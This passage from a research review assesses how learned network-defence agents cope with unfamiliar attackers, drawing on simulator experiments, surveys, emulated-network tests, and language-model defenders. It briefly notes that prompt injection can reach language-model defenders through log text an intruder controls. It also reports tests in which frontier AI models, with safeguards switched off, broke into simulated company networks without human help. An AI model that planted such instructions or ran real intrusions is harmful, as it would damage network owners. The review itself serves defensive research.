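Palmer and colleagues applied this method to network defence. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster by one of the co-authors, measures exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching to a new policy trained against the current defender. With PPO attackers in CAGE 2, this gain fell from 39.52 points for the initial defender to −12.50 for the final one, a weighted mixture of defenders from different rounds. In PrimAITE, another simulator, the gain for attackers produced by a genetic algorithm fell by 81%, from 0.0194 to 0.0036.

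This is a rare case in which researchers trained an attacker against the improved defender. The poster's interpretation of the CAGE 2 figure as "red unable to win" is too strong. True exploitability cannot be negative, because the attacker could keep its current policy. A value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the existing attackers. The defender may have become very hard to attack, or PPO may have failed to find a good attack, as it did against one of the CAGE 4 defenders that Masukawa and colleagues tested. Searching for attacks with a different method would help distinguish these explanations.

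Cost is the other obstacle, but Lanier and colleagues prove that researchers need not simulate every pairing. Suppose the pools contain $n_D$ defenders and $n_A$ attackers, and the equilibrium uses only $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them. Then it is enough to simulate

$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

pairings, because errors in the remaining payoffs cannot affect either side's regret within the pools. With 30 policies a side, of which the equilibrium uses three each, that is 171 pairings out of 900. Researchers do not know in advance which policies the equilibrium will use, so in practice they have to simulate somewhat more.

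Joint training can discover unfamiliar strategies in this way, but not exploits that are missing from the simulator.

### Recognising an unfamiliar attacker

A defender can work out which attacker it faces and switch to a suitable policy, rather than use one policy against every attacker. Foley and colleagues were surprised to find that a controller choosing between specialists outperformed each of the specialists. Farooq and Kunz's figures suggest that such a controller can tolerate some mistakes, since raising its error rate from 5% to 20% lowered its score by only about 10 points. However, it was choosing between two known attackers. CardiffUni's collapse against the half-speed Meander shows that the outcome can be much worse when a controller has to match an unfamiliar attacker to one it knows.

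One way to make a selector safer is to let it classify an attacker as unknown. Several papers build this into a behaviour tree, a program that runs through branches of checks and actions each turn. Some branches try each option until one works, and others stop as soon as a step fails. The steps can be learned policies, while their order stays readable. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added a monitor that checks for situations outside the defender's training. The tree also has a safe action, which in CAGE 2 is *Restore*.

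Switching in time to a crude fallback, the hand-written *Restore* rule, could have cut CardiffUni's loss by nearly half, if the rule does no worse against the half-speed Meander than against the original. Switching too often on false alarms would add substantially to losses, though, because a good defender normally loses fewer than 20 points against either script.

RedSwitch, the test attacker in the 2024 paper, starts as Meander and switches to BLine after a random number of turns. The switch is new to the defender, but both behaviours are familiar. Samaddar and colleagues used the same attacker in 2026 to test their method for predicting the attacker's hidden actions.

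One neural network takes two successive observations and the defender's action, and produces a short code for what the attacker did in between. A second network reconstructs the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the code, so the code must carry useful information. A third network learns to reproduce these codes, and a fourth then translates them into named actions and targets, using the simulator's true labels. The researchers trained separate models for BLine and Meander and tested them on RedSwitch without further training.

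| Attacker | Action predicted correctly, by machine | Action predicted correctly, by subnet | Turns with administrator-level intrusion, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLine | 95.3% | 99.8% | 903 |
| Meander | 77.7% | 97.5% | 82 |
| RedSwitch | 83.8% | 95.9% | 724 |

RedSwitch combines the two scripts and, as expected, falls between them on the machine-level measure. Its subnet-level accuracy is slightly below either script's, and Samaddar and colleagues found that the switch briefly puts the network into states missing from the training data. The defender still allowed fewer turns of serious intrusion than against BLine alone. This is encouraging evidence about attackers that change plan halfway through, but it does not show how the defender would perform when neither plan is familiar.

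If the tree has no model for the attacker, it cannot make a prediction, so it records what happened for later analysis. Samaddar and colleagues did not use the predictions to train better defenders, which they leave to future work, so their accuracy figures do not measure any improvement in defence.

A monitor also depends on the attacker looking unusual. If an intruder uses the stealthy exploit from Potteiger and colleagues' experiments, most turns produce no alert, just as on a quiet network. An attacker trained against both the defender and its monitor could learn to cause only familiar observations, although that might slow it down. No one appears to have published a test of the behaviour-tree defenders against such an attacker.

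### Language models as defenders

A general-purpose language model can defend a network without any training on CAGE attackers. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tried this in CAGE 4. Their software turns each observation into text, prompts the model for an action and a reason, and passes the action to the simulator. The prompt describes the job of defending a network but does not mention a game or a reward.

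They compared a team of five agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team they trained using KEEP's method. The attackers were CAGE 4's standard script and four variants that favour fast scans, slow scans, stopping services or degrading them. Averaged over these attackers, the language-model team scored −2,547 and the KEEP team −493. The KEEP team's score hardly changed with the attacker, and the language-model team did only slightly better against the slow scanner than against the rest. Against the attacker that favours stopping services, the language-model team did worse than no defence.

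Having no training attacker was therefore not enough to make this defender good, but the experiment is a poor guide to what language models can do. Each test had only two episodes. The prompt left out the option of waiting, so an agent had to keep giving orders while an earlier action was still running. It also included a warning that *Restore* could disrupt users, and in the episode Castro and colleagues examined, a language-model agent avoided that action. The agents sometimes misread messages from their teammates.

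The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the choice of defender. In preliminary tests with one language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 when the prompt also gave it the role of a security expert. The main comparison still used the expert role because it seemed to help on average across models. With so few episodes, the 922-point difference could be partly noise, but −2,547 isn't necessarily the best the model can do.

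The models are also old. The most capable one tested, o3-mini, dates from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. The language-model defenders were much slower too, averaging 4,705 seconds per run compared with 45 for the trained policies, though a real network may not need a decision every fraction of a second.

The attackers may not have been entirely new to the language model. It had not trained by playing against them, but its training text probably covered ATT&CK, network defence and perhaps CybORG itself. All the attackers also used CAGE 4's original actions. A better test would give the attacker an action that the simulator's public documentation does not describe, and check whether the model could reason out a response.

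A language-model defender with a fixed prompt and weights is as vulnerable to an attacker trained against it as any other fixed policy, but Castro and colleagues did not train such an attacker. Language models also add the weakness of prompt injection, because an intruder may be able to plant instructions in the text they read. Lanier and colleagues include these attacks in their game where the hosts are AI agents. The attacker could not try them in Castro and colleagues' simulator, which builds the model's input itself, but real logs often contain text that an intruder can influence.

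### Whether broader training fixes the weakness or moves it

The strongest argument that the weakness can be fixed is that most defenders have trained against very few kinds of attacker. BLine and Meander are only two scripts, and a defender trained on them doing badly against a third is poor evidence that training on a hundred would not help. A defender also has only a few ways to deal with a compromised machine, and different attacks often call for the same one, so it may not need to distinguish every technique in ATT&CK.

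Miles reports that researchers used GPT-4 to create 80 training networks, averaging 24 computers each. The more of these networks a defender trained on, the better it did on networks it had never seen. This is what one would expect if narrow training were the cause of defenders' failures on unfamiliar networks.

The benefit of broader training may take time to appear. KEEP's published training code replays a single network layout. Rice and colleagues compared this with training on fresh layouts and found that the defender trained on a single layout scored higher at every checkpoint before the last, but finished 70 points behind. They used only one random seed, and KEEP's results vary by more than 70 points between seeds. But if the pattern is real, researchers who run a short experiment could easily conclude that broader training does harm when it only needs longer.

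The opposing argument is that an attacker, unlike a network layout, can choose whatever the defender handles worst. A defender that copes with 95% of layouts will usually be safe on the next one, but if it copes with 95% of attack strategies, an intruder who can search for the other 5% may succeed every time. Training on more attackers helps against such an intruder only if it makes the remaining weaknesses harder to find or less damaging.

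The evidence for that is weak. Most held-out attackers recombined known actions, and FARLAND's denial-of-service attack may have been close to one from training. Further training recovered little of what KEEP lost against Wrecker. The sharpest reported fall in exploitability, in CAGE 2, relies on a PPO attacker that could not match the attackers already in the pool.

Broader training is more likely to fix the weakness when the attacker uses familiar actions in a new order, because designers can generate new orderings automatically and joint training can search for the damaging ones. It is less likely to work against new procedures, since a simulator cannot generate an exploit its designers never modelled. A defender might still learn general habits that limit the damage, such as protecting important servers before any alert arrives, but KEEP learned to resist the stealthy exploit only by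 training against it.

An experiment could test whether broader training fixes the defender's weakness or only moves it. Researchers would train defenders on 2, 10, 50 and 250 attackers, with one procedure held out from every training set. They would then freeze each defender and train new attackers against it by several methods, with and without the held-out procedure. If broader training fixes the weakness, the new attackers should do less damage as the number of training attackers rises. If it only moves the weakness, the defenders would score better against hand-written attackers, but the new attackers would do as much damage as before.

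## Surveys of the research, and tests outside simulators

Most of these experiments used the CAGE challenges, so the defenders' trouble with unfamiliar attackers might be specific to those benchmarks, but the wider field seems to train defenders in much the same way. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, found that more than half of the papers they reviewed did not fully deal with change over time, such as an attacker that adapts. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, warn designers against relying on fixed attackers. A few groups have run learned policies on emulated or physical networks, but their tests do not show how a defender would cope with an attacker it had not trained against.

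### How common fixed attackers are

McFadden and colleagues reviewed deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, across computer security. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 papers. They kept the 363 that came from highly ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 were in English, ran to more than four pages and applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as their main contribution.

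Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls, and the average paper had 5.8.

| Pitfall | Papers where clearly present | Papers where partly present | Share of the 66 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 71% |
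| Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Task not fully specified | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| Change over time not dealt with | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Gains not traced to the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Use of reinforcement learning not justified | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Environment too simple | 12 | 15 | 41% |
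| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that practice cannot meet | 10 | 9 | 29% |

The fixed attacker falls under "change over time not dealt with", but 55% is not the share of network defenders that trained against one. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and many of the others are about detecting intrusions, evading malware detectors or finding flaws in websites. The pitfall also covers changing networks and software updates. McFadden and colleagues say researchers most often ignored changes in other actors' behaviour. They give the fixed attacker as their example but don't count it separately. They also left out multi-agent reinforcement learning, which excludes much of the research in which attacker and defender learn together.

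Hicks and colleagues write that training environments for network defence have so far converged on one task, in which a defender protects a set of hosts from "one or more fixed-strategy adversaries". The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had the same problem. It reported in 2024 that its projects had typically used no more than five networks or attackers, and that this had led to overfitting. A fixed attacker is evidently normal, though nobody seems to have published an exact figure for the field.

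Two-thirds of the papers did not properly examine how much results vary between training runs (third row of the table). KEEP's scores in CAGE 4 varied widely between runs, so a performance drop measured on a single trained policy could be partly due to chance.

### Swapping the attacker in MiniCAGE

To show how a fixed attacker can affect a defender, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, Emerson and colleagues' fast version of CAGE 2. They then tested each defender against BLine, Meander and a mixture of the two.

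| Attacker in training | Score against BLine | Score against Meander | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The BLine specialist lost 85.1 more points against Meander than against BLine. Its regret against Meander was at least 43.1 points, because the Meander specialist scored that much better against the same attacker. The Meander specialist's drop against BLine was only 18.0 points, mainly because it was already poor against Meander, the attacker it had trained on. The smaller drop does not show that it was more robust, since its regret against BLine was at least 60.0 points.

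McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on both attackers reduces the problem. The defender trained on both did better against Meander than the BLine specialist, whose score collapsed, and better against BLine than the Meander specialist, which scored poorly. On the mixture, however, it beat the BLine specialist by only 1.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. It also scored about 20 points worse than each specialist against that specialist's own attacker. The experiment had no third attacker, so it cannot show whether the broader training helped against an unfamiliar one.

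A second experiment changed only who moves first in each turn. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second lost only about 5 points when the order changed. An arbitrary simulator rule can thus lower a defender's score by 55 points even when the attacker's strategy stays the same. Real networks have no turns, so a defender that fails on a real network may be failing because the simulator's rules don't apply there, rather than because of the attacker's behaviour.

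### Expert advice on designing attackers

Hicks and colleagues based their guidelines on an online workshop they ran in November 2025 for 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. In each of three sessions, the participants answered set questions on a shared whiteboard and then discussed them. The organisers looked for recurring themes in the whiteboards and their own notes, and participants could contribute to the paper afterwards. The guidelines are therefore informed opinion, and they are not independent of the review of pitfalls, because Hicks, Bates, Foley and McFadden co-wrote both papers.

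The group accepts a fixed, deterministic attacker as a starting point because this makes a new environment easier to debug. After that, it wants environments to support attackers that act with some randomness, switch strategy and adapt to the defender. It recommends training attacker and defender against each other where feasible. It also suggests using language models to drive attackers, which could produce varied behaviour without a designer scripting each kind.

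Before writing any code, designers are advised to state the attacker's goals, tactics, techniques and procedures, to say which of these they are unsure about, and to justify the length of an episode. Some intruders gain access months or years before they act, and a defender trained in short episodes with a reset at the end cannot learn to deal with them. Training against the standard CAGE 4 attacker has a milder form of the same limitation, because that attacker never chooses to wait.

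This fits the experimental results well. CardiffUni failed against attackers that merely paused, and training against an attacker that paused and behaved randomly would have exposed that weakness early. But the guidelines do not specify how many attackers are enough or how different they should be. Hicks and colleagues also report no test in which training against a more varied attacker produced a better defence on a real network.

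### Moving an attack policy to another simulator

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how faithfully the environment reproduces the network, its users and its attackers, and how the designer turns these into observations, actions, turns and rewards. Researchers can close most of this gap while still using only one attacker. If they train a defender in a simulator and then run the same attack on real machines, they learn whether the simulated network was good enough, but very little about how the defender handles unfamiliar attackers.

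Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, studied how attack policies transfer between simulators, so their results bear on defenders only indirectly. They trained an attacker in Cyberwheel and ran it in two other simulators, NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim, without further training. Because the simulators describe networks differently and offer different actions, Saika and colleagues wrote code that translates each simulator's observations into a common description of how far the attack has got on each host. They also wrote code that turns the attacker's choice of host into a suitable action in the new simulator.

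Even after this translation, the same number can mean different things in two simulators, for example because their simulated computer networks differ in size. The researchers added a neural network, the encoder, that converts observations into a form from which a second neural network cannot identify the simulator.

| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
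| No proper translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the gap in the attacker's success rate between the two simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points. The gap shrank because the attacker did worse in Cyberwheel. Its success rate in NetSecGame, which matters more for transfer, also fell slightly. The encoder was much more useful in CyberBattleSim, where the attacker won all 20 test episodes with it and none without it.

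The paper's abstract also reports that, on emulated machines, transferred policies behaved much like policies trained for that environment, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085 (0 means that two distributions are identical). But policies that behave similarly may not be equally successful, and the paper leaves full emulation results to future work.

These tests keep the attacker the same and change the network, whereas the question about defenders is what happens when the attacker changes. They show that a policy can lose more than half its wins when only the simulator changes. If researchers moved a defender to a new simulator and changed the attacker at the same time, they would not know which change had caused a drop. The translation method could still help them test a defender against attackers that other groups trained elsewhere.

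### Training directly on an emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, train the defender on emulated machines from the start, which avoids the move from simulator to network. Their network has eight Linux hosts running real services with real vulnerabilities. Software imitates users who browse websites, log in to servers, query databases and copy files. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a host, monitor it more closely, plant a decoy on it or do nothing.

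An episode of 100 decisions takes a little over eight minutes. With eight copies of the network running for three days, training could include at most about 4,100 episodes, or 410,000 decisions. By comparison, Le and Stadler's CAGE 2 defenders trained for 4 million turns. To make up for the shortage, FOE-Dreamer learns a model of how the network responds and practises inside it. One part of the model represents what the defender can influence, and another represents user activity. A separate neural network summarises how the attacker has been behaving.

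Both scripted attackers check for decoys. The Avoidant attacker withdraws from a host at the first suspicious sign, while the Enticed attacker tolerates such signs if the target seems valuable.

| Defender | Score against Avoidant | Score against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow (standard learning algorithm) | −102 | −76 |
| IQN (standard learning algorithm) | −118 | −84 |
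| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

These are averages over five training runs, and FOE-Dreamer's lead over the other learned defenders is larger than the variation between runs. The results are good evidence that a defender can learn from real software in a few days. Du and Kiekintveld did not test a simulator-trained defender on the same network, so the results don't show how much one would have lost there.

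The test attackers were the same as the training attackers. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that they have not demonstrated transfer to unseen kinds of attacker, and they exclude attackers that learn. The part of FOE-Dreamer that summarises the attacker may be a weakness against unfamiliar attackers, because it was trained on only two kinds of behaviour. It learned by predicting the attacker's next action and target, with the correct answers supplied by the testbed. An intruder who behaves like the Avoidant attacker at first and the Enticed one later could mislead it, much as the half-speed Meander misled CardiffUni's selector. Even with familiar attackers, the defender sometimes isolated and rebooted hosts repeatedly while it was uncertain which one it faced.

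### The UK programme's live test

The UK programme's tests have come closer to a real network. In 2024 it reported that a learned defender, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst, had responded to a live attack at machine speed. The defender trained in a simplified simulation and then ran on a physical testbed with sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. It is meant to contain attacks in places with no security specialist until someone can repair the damage.

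The programme described the defender's response to three stages of the attack. When malware on one machine contacted its controller, the defender dismissed an alert and then blocked that connection. When the machine began scanning the network, the defender blocked traffic from it. When the attacker tried to guess login passwords, the defender again dismissed an alert before blocking the connection. The programme judged all three responses suitable, comparable to a human defender's, and precise enough to leave other traffic alone.

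It did not report how many attacks the defender faced, how often it succeeded, how a simple rule would have performed, or whether the live attack differed from those in training. The simulation used configurable attacker profiles, and scanning and password guessing are obvious choices for them, so the attack may well have been familiar. The test is therefore evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulation to physical machines, but it does not show whether the policy can handle an attacker who behaves differently from those in training.

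The same is true of a later transfer in the programme, from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, an environment with virtual machines and physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Short reports some success there, after significant engineering effort. As of 2024, the programme's defenders had also succeeded only on small networks, the largest of which had about 20 nodes.

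### Whether anyone uses a learned defender

None of these tests took place on a production network, meaning one that an organisation depends on for its daily work. Du and Kiekintveld tested on what they call an "operational network", by which they mean an emulated one, and they leave transfer to a production network for future work. The UK programme was developing concepts for military equipment at least two generations away.

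Some commercial products come closer. The UK programme noted in 2024 that platforms for automating incident response had begun to use machine learning to decide how to respond to an attack. That description could fit a system that learns from analysts' past decisions, or one that recommends actions for a person to approve, so it does not show that any product uses a policy learned by trial and error against a simulated attacker. A company or defence ministry could also be using such a policy without publishing the details, so it is unclear whether any are in production use.

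### How likely an unmodelled attacker now is

A defender's weakness against unfamiliar attacks matters more if such attacks are common. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, weaken one reason to expect them to be rare, which is that finding a new way into a well-protected network takes skill and time.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

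AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both did original security research along the way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

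For a simulator-trained defender, the most important detail of AISI's test is that nobody planted a route for the models to find. In CybORG, a designer creates every way into a machine, and even Trident's attackers could only rearrange the actions they were given. The models in AISI's test found routes that nobody had written down. Such a route may still fit a familiar ATT&CK label, as the stealthy exploit that defeated KEEP did.

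The test has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public might not be able to get the same help. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. No security team or automated defender was watching the network, so the models went unchallenged for five hours, which is a long time for an intruder. They had no need to hide and may have left traces that even a mediocre defender would notice.

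AISI measured what the models can do, not how often real intruders do it. But intruders have started to use AI. Version 20 of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. These developments suggest that a deployed defender is more likely than it was a year ago to meet a procedure missing from its training, but the available evidence is not enough to estimate how much more likely.

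Models like these could also make better test attackers. They are too slow and expensive for ordinary training. At $50 an attack, the 120,000 episodes in FARLAND's longest training runs would cost $6 million, but a hundred attacks against a fixed defender would cost about $5,000. Running those attacks on a network like Zero Energy, with and without a learned defender, would show whether the defender can stop an attacker whose methods its designers did not choose.
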